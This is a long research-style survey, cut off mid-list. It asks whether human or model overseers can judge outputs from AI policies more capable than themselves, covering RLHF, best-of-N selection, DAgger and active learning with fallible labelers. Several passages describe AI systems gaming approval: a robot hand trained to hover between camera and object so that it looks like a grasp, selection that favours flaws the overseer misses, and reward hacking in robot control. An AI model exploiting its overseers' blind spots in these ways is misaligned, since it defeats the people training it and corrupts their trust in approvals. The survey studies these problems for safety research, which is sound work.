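# Can overseers reliably judge outputs that only a more capable policy would produce?

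## What it means to judge the work of a more capable policy

Much of the training of present AI systems relies on judgements. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for a good output, but people can tell whether an output is good, or which of two is better. People or other AI systems therefore judge the system's outputs, and developers use the judgements to train the next version. This works as long as the judgements are right often enough. That becomes doubtful when the system is better at the task than its judges, because its outputs then include things that the judges have rarely seen or cannot check.

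The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that produces an output or an action for each input. The *overseer* is the person (a *rater*) or model (a *judge*) that judges the policy's outputs. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill at a task between the policy and its overseer.

### The training loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the loop, which the AI company Anthropic used to train a chat assistant.

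1. A crowdworker, someone doing paid piecework online, writes a message, and the policy writes two replies. Outputs that come from the current policy, as opposed to an older model or a human author, are *on-policy data*.
2. The crowdworker picks the better reply.
3. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict the overseer's judgements. It gives each reply a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is $1/(1+e^{r(B)-r(A)})$. A lead of one point means a predicted 73%.
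4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, shifts the policy towards replies with high scores.

The process then returns to step 1 with the new policy. Anthropic repeated this cycle about once a week for some five weeks. The reward model is used because human judgement is slow. Crowdworkers supplied roughly 160,000 comparisons in all, while reinforcement learning used about half a million prompts. DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that predates chat assistants, also relied on collecting labels on the learner's own outputs.

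*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) models the judging step as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where the feedback $y$ depends on the human $H$, the sampled output $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$. The quality of $x$ affects the feedback only through the human's judgment, and any errors in that judgment carry over into later steps.

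Some current methods do not use a reward model. In *RARE* (2026), for example, a model judge scores each sampled output against a list of written criteria. The reward is the total score, scaled to between 0 and 1. Where known answers or software tests exist, an automatic check can replace the overseer.

### Overseer error and reward-model error

A rater who approves a proof with a hidden gap makes an overseer error. If the rater would have caught the gap, but the reward model was trained on few proofs of this kind and gives it a high score, that is a reward-model error. Reward-model error can occur even if every training label is correct, since many different scoring rules fit the same finite set of labels. Fresh labels on current outputs help with reward-model error but not with overseer error, because a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

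Bai and colleagues found that their latest reward model picked the reply that crowdworkers preferred 74% of the time on outputs from the initial model, 70% on outputs already filtered by an earlier reward model, and 67% on outputs from the policies in the weekly loop. These figures measure how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, which is easy to confuse with whether those choices were correct. The paper gives several reasons to expect such a fall: finer distinctions are harder to draw, the data contain fewer very good replies to learn from, and two good replies lie closer together in quality. All of these could lower the figure even if the raters made no mistakes, although less consistent raters would lower it too.

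The overseers also made errors. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links, a preference that a better reward model would have learned more accurately.

### Why judgement may get worse

Three separate things can go wrong as the policy improves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses all three, among other problems, for AI agents that do safety research under human review.

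One reason reviewers may miss a flaw is that it is unfamiliar. They know the mistakes that people make, but an AI system may make others. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Anyone could spot the mistake once warned about it, and experience with the policy's outputs could plausibly solve the problem.

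Experience doesn't help when the overseer has no way to verify an output, because the argument is too hard to follow or the overseer can't see the decisive fact. The overseer then needs better tools, more time or assistance. *Scalable oversight* methods aim to provide these, usually with AI help, so that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system accurately.

Selection for approval can also make a policy's errors harder for its overseer to catch, even if the overseer doesn't change and the policy gains no real skill. Training discourages the errors that the overseer catches and rewards those it doesn't notice, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that this overseer misses.

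In practice the causes combine. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. The raters could not verify the grasp because the images hid depth. But a hand moving at random would seldom have ended up between them and the object, and this one did so consistently only because it was trained on their approval.

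### A worse overseer with safer approvals

The harm from a weak overseer depends on how often the policy is wrong. An overseer's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs it approves. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of right outputs and has a false-positive rate of 20%. If the policy is right half the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the overseer approves 450 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so 18% of approved outputs are wrong. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the overseer approves 810 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, and the share falls to 2.4%. The table also includes a case where the overseer has become much worse at catching errors.

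| Outputs that are right | Approved outputs that are wrong, at a false-positive rate of 20% | The same, at a false-positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 47% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |

From the top left to the bottom right, the false-positive rate quadruples, yet approvals become twice as safe. In general, the odds that an approved output is wrong equal the odds before judging, multiplied by the false-positive rate and divided by the approval rate for right outputs. A fourfold rise in the false-positive rate therefore leaves approvals equally safe if the odds before judging fall fourfold, which happens here when the policy is right 80% of the time.

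The approvals are safer because the policy makes fewer errors, though. The overseer's review cuts the share of errors from 50% to 18% in the top left, but only from 10% to 9% in the bottom right. Approval also becomes a much weaker training signal. If it is used as the reward, a right output earns on average 0.7 more than a wrong one in the top left, but only 0.1 more in the bottom right.

A judge can approve far more wrong answers when they come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the incorrect maths solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a much stronger one. Judges in general still approved most correct solutions. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface slips, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then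 reasoned consistently from it. The experiment shows that errors get harder to catch as the model producing them gets stronger. Because it compared finished models and trained none, it doesn't show how much selection during training adds to the effect.

An average over all tasks can also hide how unreliable approvals are on the hard ones. On problems where the policy is right only 10% of the time, even the good overseer from the table, with its 20% false-positive rate, approves two wrong outputs for every right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency. A model made up to eight attempts at each maths problem, an automatic check approved solutions with the expected final answer, and three mathematics PhDs then reread a sample of the approved solutions. They rejected 28% of those for problems where the model needed two attempts to produce both an approved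 and a failed solution, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Many of the rejected solutions had reached the expected answer through broken reasoning. The exact figures are uncertain because each group held only 100 solutions and only one mathematician read each, but the rise is what the arithmetic predicts. Two model judges that reread larger samples found far fewer errors, at most 24% in any group.

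### How selection finds the overseer's blind spots

The table's figures assume that outputs are drawn at random, but training favours the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose a flaw occurs once in 1,000 samples and always gets the top score. If developers draw $N$ samples and keep the best-scoring one, they will select a flawed output whenever one appears, which has a probability of $1-(1-0.001)^N$. With 16 samples, the number Bai and colleagues mostly used when they filtered replies this way, the probability is 1.6%. With 1,000 samples it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. An audit of 200 random outputs would miss the flaw 82% of the time. An overseer can therefore have a very low false-positive rate on ordinary outputs and still select a flawed one more often than not.

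Real scores are less clear-cut. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the general case by comparing the highest-scoring right output with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, that right outputs score 1.5 points higher on average, and that the standard deviation is 1 for right outputs and 1.5 for wrong ones. Selection helps when there are few samples, because the higher average of right outputs matters more than the wider spread of wrong ones. As samples are added, the spread comes to matter more, and the top scores increasingly belong to wrong outputs. The paper's approximation puts the crossover at $\exp\left(\frac{1.5^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right)$, or about 90 samples. If the spreads were equal, there would be no crossover, and more samples would keep helping.

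Selection by an imperfect overseer can help or harm, as a robotics experiment shows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, with an imperfect check choosing among sampled actions. In one group of tasks, chosen because it showed the problem strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of samples rose from 30 to 75. Over all 60 cases, going from one sample to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain that a perfect check would have given. It cut safety violations by only about a fifth as much as a perfect check would have.

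Repeated training can compound the effect, because each update may make the favoured flaw more common in the next batch. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a policy that trains against a fixed automatic check. In their idealised model, the approval rate can never fall during training, but the share of approved outputs that are wrong can rise or fall. If the approval rate rises from 60% to 80% while that share rises from 20% to 45%, outputs that are both approved and right fall from 48% of the total to 44%. As wrong outputs make up more of the approved outputs, they contribute more to the next update, which tends to make them more common still. *Overoptimisation* is training that keeps raising the measured reward after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

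### The need for gold labels

The reassuring case in the table assumes we know that the policy has improved, and approvals cannot establish that. An overseer with an 80% false-positive rate approves 85% of the outputs of a policy that is right half the time and 89% of the outputs of one that is right 90% of the time. Telling these policies apart, or measuring a false-positive rate, requires *gold labels*, which are trusted verdicts on outputs, given by someone or something other than the overseer in question.

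Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrongly approved outputs from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, output, verdict and internal quantity of the policy. The record would be exactly the same whether all approved outputs were right or some were wrong. The proof assumes the monitor has no outside knowledge about which outputs are right. An informed person usually has some, but that knowledge then serves as the gold label. Collecting more approvals from the same source is no substitute for it because, as Casper and colleagues point out, an evaluation that uses the same human approval as the training will tend to fail in the same places.

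Trusted verdicts are hard to get for work that only a few specialists could do, unlike school arithmetic, and this is the work where a policy can become more capable than its overseers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) obtained the reference answers for *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations, from experts in each area. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model had been right in every one of those cases. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine apparent model errors on existing benchmarks. In three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent errors came from faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading.

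When the policy is mostly right, even a small error rate in the gold labels can badly distort the overseer's measured false-positive rate. In the earlier example, the policy is right 90% of the time and the overseer has a 20% false-positive rate. If the answer key wrongly fails 5% of right outputs, it marks 145 of 1,000 outputs as wrong, of which 45 are in fact right. The overseer approves 20 of the 100 real errors and about 40 of the 45 right outputs, so its measured false-positive rate is 42%, more than twice the true figure. Wrong outputs that the key marks as right attract less attention. For four of its six benchmarks, the audit by Ansari and colleagues covered only questions on which graders had failed every attempt by the model, so it could find mistaken rejections but not mistaken approvals.

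Researchers therefore mostly study the problem using substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two: tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert struggles to judge, and finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data. In the expert-marked tasks, researchers create the gap in ability by choosing a weak overseer, so the findings apply to a policy more capable than any expert only if its overseers fail in similar ways.

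## DAgger and its assumption about the expert

DAgger comes from *imitation learning*, in which an expert shows how to do a task and a policy, called the learner, learns to act in the same way. The expert has the overseer's role but supplies the right action instead of a verdict. DAgger's mathematical guarantee makes clear what the method needs from the expert.

### Why copying can fail

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which records an expert at work and trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, the ALVINN driving project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network had only five hidden units, yet it learned to drive from camera images well enough to cross North America.

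The recordings cover only situations that the expert gets into. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows how to get back from the edge of the road. A learner that drifts a little sees a view that was missing from its training data, and is more likely to make another mistake there and drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the worst case. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's action with probability $e$ in the states that the expert visits. The learner's first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, and it can increase the loss on up to $T$ steps. The expected extra loss is therefore at most $T^2e$. With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, this bound is 10, whereas 100 independent predictions with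 the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average. On some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$.

The same paper shows the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a cloned driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of human driving it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and so never showed what to do right next to one.

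### The algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the expert's labels in the states that the learner reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first learner on the recording.
2. The current learner performs the task. Optionally, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the expert's or the learner's action takes effect, with the expert's share shrinking from round to round. This keeps early, clumsy learners from spending all their time in states that a better one would never see.
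3. The expert labels every state visited with the action that the expert would take there.
4. Developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new learner on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, they keep the learner that does best in validation.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. Mario learned to get unstuck because the later data included places where earlier learners had been stuck against a wall.

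### What the guarantee promises

Let $e$ now be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that the learner itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to later cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a series of runs. In the first, the learner acts throughout. In the next, the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each run differs from the one before it at a single step. The change matters only if learner and expert disagree at that step, and it then adds at most $u$. Over $T$ steps this gives

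$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uTe,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

Making $e$ small is still difficult, because each retraining changes the states that the learner visits. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its average error over the rounds and the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected. A *no-regret* algorithm shrinks this gap to zero as the rounds go on. At least one of the learners it produces must then do about as well in its own states as the best single policy does on the whole collection. After a number of rounds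 roughly proportional to $uT$, the bound above holds for that learner, up to a constant, with $e$ replaced by the error of the best policy in hindsight.

Ross and colleagues prove the no-regret property for a smooth, bowl-shaped training loss. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) show that this property can fail when the loss is the number of wrong actions and the learner must pick each round's policy from a fixed class. They restore it by allowing mixtures of policies.

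Low regret also doesn't mean good performance. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a racing car that turns onto a muddy track instead of the paved road, then does exactly what the expert would do on mud. It disagrees with the expert only once, so $e$ is tiny. The lost time is counted in $u$, because even the expert would finish late from the muddy track.

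### When the expert is wrong

The bound only compares the learner with the expert. The error $e$ counts disagreements with the expert, and the right-hand side starts from the expert's own cost. DAgger never uses the true cost of an action, which the learner may be unable to observe. If the expert is poor, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the learner is not much worse than that expert.

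The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each move, so that was no concern there. But when a policy is more capable than the overseer acting as its expert, it can be right where the overseer is wrong. DAgger then counts the right action as an error, and the next round of training discourages it.

To see what this can cost, replace the expert in the argument above with an ideal policy that always acts correctly. Suppose the real expert is wrong at rate $h$ in the states that the learner visits. The learner can act wrongly only where it disagrees with the expert or where the expert is wrong, so its error rate is at most $e + h$, and

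$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{ideal}) + uT(e + h),$$

with $u$ now measured as if the ideal policy took over after a mistake. Take $T = 100$, $u = 1$ and $e = 0.01$. The bound is 1 if the expert is never wrong, 2 if $h$ is 0.01, and 11 if $h$ is 0.10. Further rounds of DAgger can lower $e$ but do nothing to correct the expert, and with $h = 0.10$ even perfect imitation leaves a bound of 10.

The true extra cost may be well below this upper bound, because many wrong actions cost far less than $u$, and a learner that disagrees with a mistaken expert may be right. For example, if a learner always acts correctly but the expert gives a wrong label at random 10% of the time, then $e$ and $h$ are both 0.10 and the bound is 20, but the true extra cost is zero.

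A learner can outperform its labels if the errors in them are random. Laskey and colleagues randomised labels with probability 0.3 in a simulated grid world, and the learner still matched the performance of the error-free expert, though it needed more data. Correct labels in similar states outnumber scattered errors, so the learner can still find the right action. But if the expert makes the same mistake every time in a given kind of state, the learner has no correct labels to learn from there.

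*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general analysis of experts that make random errors. Its expert follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the noise never picks the right action, only about one demonstration in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without an error. If the same noisy expert instead labels the states the learner visits, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially, because an expert error makes one label wrong without affecting the rest of the run.

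So interaction can help a great deal with a fallible expert, provided its errors fit the noise model, in which the expert chooses the right action with probability at least $1-\eta$ in every state. If the learner doesn't know the noise in advance, the guarantee also requires, in effect, that the expert be more likely to choose the right action than any single wrong one. An expert with a blind spot fails that condition in the states it misjudges, which are the ones that matter here.

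Different experts may have different blind spots. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) surveys methods including MEGA-DAgger, which learns from several imperfect experts by filtering out unsafe demonstrations and rating the experts on criteria specific to each scenario. The method needs a source for these criteria, which partly replace gold labels.

### Valuing actions by what the expert could do next

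DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which can lead to serious mistakes. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate because it would go straight, so a learner trained only to agree with the expert may learn to drive off the cliff.

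Their alternative, AggreVaTe, scores actions by their consequences. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes. The total cost from that moment on becomes the label for the action. The next learner trains to choose actions with low cost, and the rounds continue as in DAgger. Going over the cliff now gets a very high cost, because the expert cannot recover from it. The learner can also improve on the expert a little, by choosing an action that the expert would not have chosen but that turns out well when the expert takes over.

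The method still values every position by what the expert could do with it. Suppose the expert is a decent chess player and the learner has become a better one. In some position the learner can either play a quiet move or sacrifice a piece for an attack.

| Move | Expert's chance of winning from there | Learner's chance of winning from there |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 50% | 60% |
| Sacrifice | 30% | 80% |

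AggreVaTe uses only the middle column, so it trains the learner to play the quiet move and gives up 20 percentage points. The rules of chess decide each game correctly, and the expert really would lose most games after the sacrifice, so this shortfall doesn't come from an error in judgment.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy et al., 2015) proves that when a suboptimal expert finishes each run, a learner can have vanishing regret on its training labels and still do arbitrarily worse than it would after changing a single decision. The paper's method lets the current learner finish some runs and the expert finish the others, so that positions that are good for the learner also get credit. This works if the final result can be scored without the expert, as in chess. If only the overseer can judge the result, the same overseer has to recognize when the learner's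 continuation is better than the expert's.

Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that the mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If only the expert can drive a narrow shortcut between cliffs, AggreVaTe will favour the shortcut, and the learner may fall off a cliff even though it could have managed the longer, safer road.

### People who label without being in control

The rate $h$ applies to the learner's states, and DAgger is designed to have the expert label states that the expert would not have got into. The labeling is also unnatural, because the expert says what to do without doing it.

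Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then did two further tasks in varying order. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 recordings of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked the correct movement with a mouse. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on the marked recordings about 40%.

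The robot's own attempts led it into awkward positions that needed more complicated corrections, which explains some of the gap. But the labels were also inconsistent. Five participants steered the arm and then tried to give matching labels through the marking interface. Their labels correlated with their steering at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. Since the same people were doing the same task, the difference came from how they had to express their judgement.

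*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people need to feel the effect of their own actions to act well. A driver whose steering never takes effect gets no feedback. If control jumps back and forth between driver and learner, as in the mixed version of DAgger, the car seems to respond late and the driver may overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver watches the learner, takes the wheel when the car gets into danger, and hands it back once the car is safe. Only the driver's actions while in control become labels.

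In a simulation of weaving between parked cars, Kelly and colleagues' method led to faster and steadier learning than DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect that the labels had got worse, but they didn't measure this separately. In a real car among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times, DAgger's once and theirs never, but they consider the test too small to settle much.

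They also note that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. That makes it less useful to an overseer who is less capable than the policy and so may not know when to take over. ThriftyDAgger instead has the robot ask for help in states it estimates to be new or risky. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that how well this works depends on how accurate those estimates are.

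### How much interaction is needed

Training only on the expert's demonstrations avoids asking experts to label unfamiliar states, which they may do badly. For over a decade, the $T^2e$ bound seemed to rule this out for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning can avoid much of the quadratic growth in error if it is trained with *log loss*. This loss is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, rather than a count of wrong actions. It is already the usual loss for training language models on text.

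For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, and $R$ the range of the total reward for a run. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and 14,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 1% of $R$, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If reward accumulates at every step then $R$ itself grows with $T$, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable.

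The proof uses the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's, because the two go through the same states until they first disagree. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most $R$. Training with log loss makes the chance of disagreement small because it fits the probability of entire demonstrations. The old bound is still correct if we assume only a low error rate per step.

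Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general under the same assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not noticeably increase with task length. It did increase when the learner had to close brackets in the right order, a task where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

The assumptions are substantial. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It needs more demonstrations if the expert acts partly at random. Continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, cause a separate problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which the expert's runs contain no information about how to correct a small deviation, which can then grow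 exponentially.

Interaction can also help a learner that is too simple to represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can query the expert in the states it reaches needs only to represent how well the expert would do after each action, which is often simpler than the expert's policy. They also prove that representing this is not enough in general when the learner has only fixed demonstrations. In their experiments, the advantage of interaction was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

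The length of a task is therefore a weaker reason for interaction with the expert than it once seemed. The stronger reasons are random errors by the expert, continuous actions and a learner too limited to copy the expert exactly. If good demonstrations exist and the learner can copy them, developers can train on them without asking the expert to label unfamiliar states. But the log-loss guarantee, like DAgger's, is relative to the expert. A policy meant to surpass the expert has to produce outputs that no demonstration contains, and copying provides no way to tell which of those outputs are good.

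## Active learning when the labeler is fallible

In DAgger, the expert labels whichever states the learner's behaviour leads to. In *active learning*, the learner instead selects, from many unlabeled examples, those whose labels are likely to be most informative. The labeler has the overseer's role, and the number of labels the learner needs depends heavily on whether the labeler is unreliable on those examples.

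### Searching for a threshold

Suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1, with label 1 above some unknown threshold and label 0 below it. If the labeler is always right, the learner can ask about 0.5, then about the midpoint of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Ten questions confine the threshold to an interval shorter than 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, the learner would need on the order of 1,000 labels, because few examples fall near the threshold. In general, binary search reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, while random examples need about $1/\epsilon$, as Zhu (2023) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Savings this large are typical only of fairly simple problems with favourable noise.

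A labeler who errs at random 20% of the time, regardless of the example, does little harm, because the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. But a learner that uses binary search to find a threshold soon asks only about examples very close to it, which are the hardest to label. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) cites evidence that the examples a model is uncertain about are also harder for human annotators.

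### A labeler who errs or abstains near the threshold

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse a labeler who can give a wrong label or say "I don't know". Let $\Delta$ be an example's distance from the threshold. Leaving out constants, their main case has two conditions:

- The labeler abstains with probability at most $1-\Delta^\alpha$.
- When the labeler does answer, the answer is wrong with probability at most $\frac{1}{2}(1-\Delta^\beta)$.

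Right at the threshold, the labeler may never answer, and any answer it gives may be no better than chance. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow a less reliable labeler. The learner needs $\epsilon^{-\alpha-2\beta}$ questions, up to logarithmic factors, to find the threshold to within $\epsilon$.

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the worst labeler the conditions allow answers one question in 100 at a distance of 0.01, and 50.5% of those answers are right. Detecting this one-percentage-point lead of right answers over wrong ones takes about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ answers, and therefore about a million questions, compared with seven for a perfect labeler.

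The learner can do far better if it also uses the abstentions. Yan and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly asks about three points that divide the current interval into quarters. If the labeler answers more often at the left point than at the middle one, the threshold must be nearer the middle one, so the learner can discard the leftmost quarter without using the answers themselves. This requires a stronger condition, that the labeler's answer rate falls by at least a fixed fraction each time the distance to the threshold shrinks by a third. The number of questions then grows only as $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$, which is 100 in the example before constant factors. In practice, telling an answer rate of 1% from 2% takes a couple of thousand questions at each point, still far fewer than a million. Yan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case, and theirs works without being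 given $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in advance.

An honest "I don't know" is more useful to a learner than a guess. Suppose one labeler guesses at random with probability $1-\Delta$, another abstains with the same probability, and both are otherwise right. They give equally many useless replies, but the learner needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ questions with the guesser and about $\epsilon^{-1}$ with the abstainer, because only the guesser can mislead it with wrong labels.

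But abstentions help locate the threshold only if their rate varies with difficulty. If the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the abstentions don't show where in that range the threshold lies. The analysis also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. A person asked the same question twice will often repeat the same mistake, so an overseer's second answer may add very little information.

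### Uncertain examples that teach nothing

Many active learners use *uncertainty sampling*, which requests labels for the examples the current model is least sure of. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, show that this can waste labels. When an example is equally likely to be labeled positive or negative, no classifier can predict its label better than chance, so it hardly matters what the learner predicts. But the learner never becomes certain about such examples, so it keeps requesting labels for them. For any sufficiently large budget of $B$ labels, Zhu and Nowak construct a problem on which these wasted requests cause every learner of this kind to have an expected error that exceeds the best achievable by an amount at least proportional to $1/B$.

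Their alternative lets the learner abstain from predicting, for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. The learner keeps all the candidate models that fit its labels well and uses them to compute lower and upper bounds on $\eta(x)$. With a tolerance $\gamma$ of 0.05, it treats a new example in one of three ways.

| Bounds on $\eta(x)$ | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | Predicts a positive label without asking, since the whole range is above one half |
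| 0.46 to 0.53 | Abstains without asking, since the whole range is within 0.05 of one half |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | Asks for the label |

The learner stops requesting labels for an example once it has established that the label is close to a coin toss. The number of labels it needs grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, whatever the noise, though it also grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Without abstention, no learner can achieve this rate in general, because telling $\eta(x)=\frac{1}{2}+\epsilon$ from $\frac{1}{2}-\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ labels.

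Zhu and Nowak suggest leaving the abstained cases to a human expert, as in medical imaging. This helps less when the labeler was already the best expert available. Abstaining is also harmless in their setting only because the labels in those cases really are unpredictable. If an overseer can't tell whether a proof is valid, the labels may look random even though the proof is either valid or not, and the answer may matter a great deal. A learner that abstains on such a proof saves labels but doesn't find out whether it is valid.

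These results concern worst cases and very small errors. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) looked for the same problem at ordinary accuracy, using simple classifiers on three small public datasets with budgets of 20 to 120 labels. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the budgets. Uy then corrupted up to 30% of the labels, either evenly or mostly among hard examples. On a breast cancer dataset, at six of the eight noise rates, concentrating the errors on hard examples reduced the advantage by about one point more than spreading them evenly. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference, and the average advantage never fell below zero. So fairly noisy labels need not make active learning worse than random selection. But the simulation kept every example's error rate below 45%, so a majority vote of repeated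 labels would always have tended towards the correct label.

Active learning can fail even when the labels are correct. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested it on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images, in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021). They ran eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, the largest with 900,000 examples to choose from. Each model started with a labeled set and repeatedly chose another batch of examples, whose labels came from the dataset. None of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

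To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues tracked how much confidence a model placed in each correct answer during training. In these datasets, 25–30% of examples had low confidence throughout, which means the model never learned them. The selection methods chose many of these examples early on and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. The researchers inspected 100 hard examples from each of two datasets, and all fell into a few groups. Some questions required the model to read text in the image or know outside facts. Others required several steps of reasoning, or were too vague to have one right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

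When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly examples of this kind, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This explains the failure but isn't a practical remedy, because they identified the examples by training on labels for the entire pool. Label errors were rare, so the main cause was the models' own limits. A model that could read would have learned from the questions about text. A learner can't determine from uncertainty alone whether it lacks a label, can't use one, or has asked a question with no single answer.

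### Cheap and costly labelers

Developers often have a cheap labeler who makes mistakes and an expensive one they trust. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of a medical resident and an experienced physician who label images. The physician's labels are treated as correct, and the aim is to request as few of them as possible.

Their algorithm keeps track of which classifiers are still plausible and works in rounds.

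1. If all plausible classifiers agree on an example, the learner infers its label without asking anyone.
2. From the examples on which they disagree, the learner takes a sample and gets labels from both labelers.
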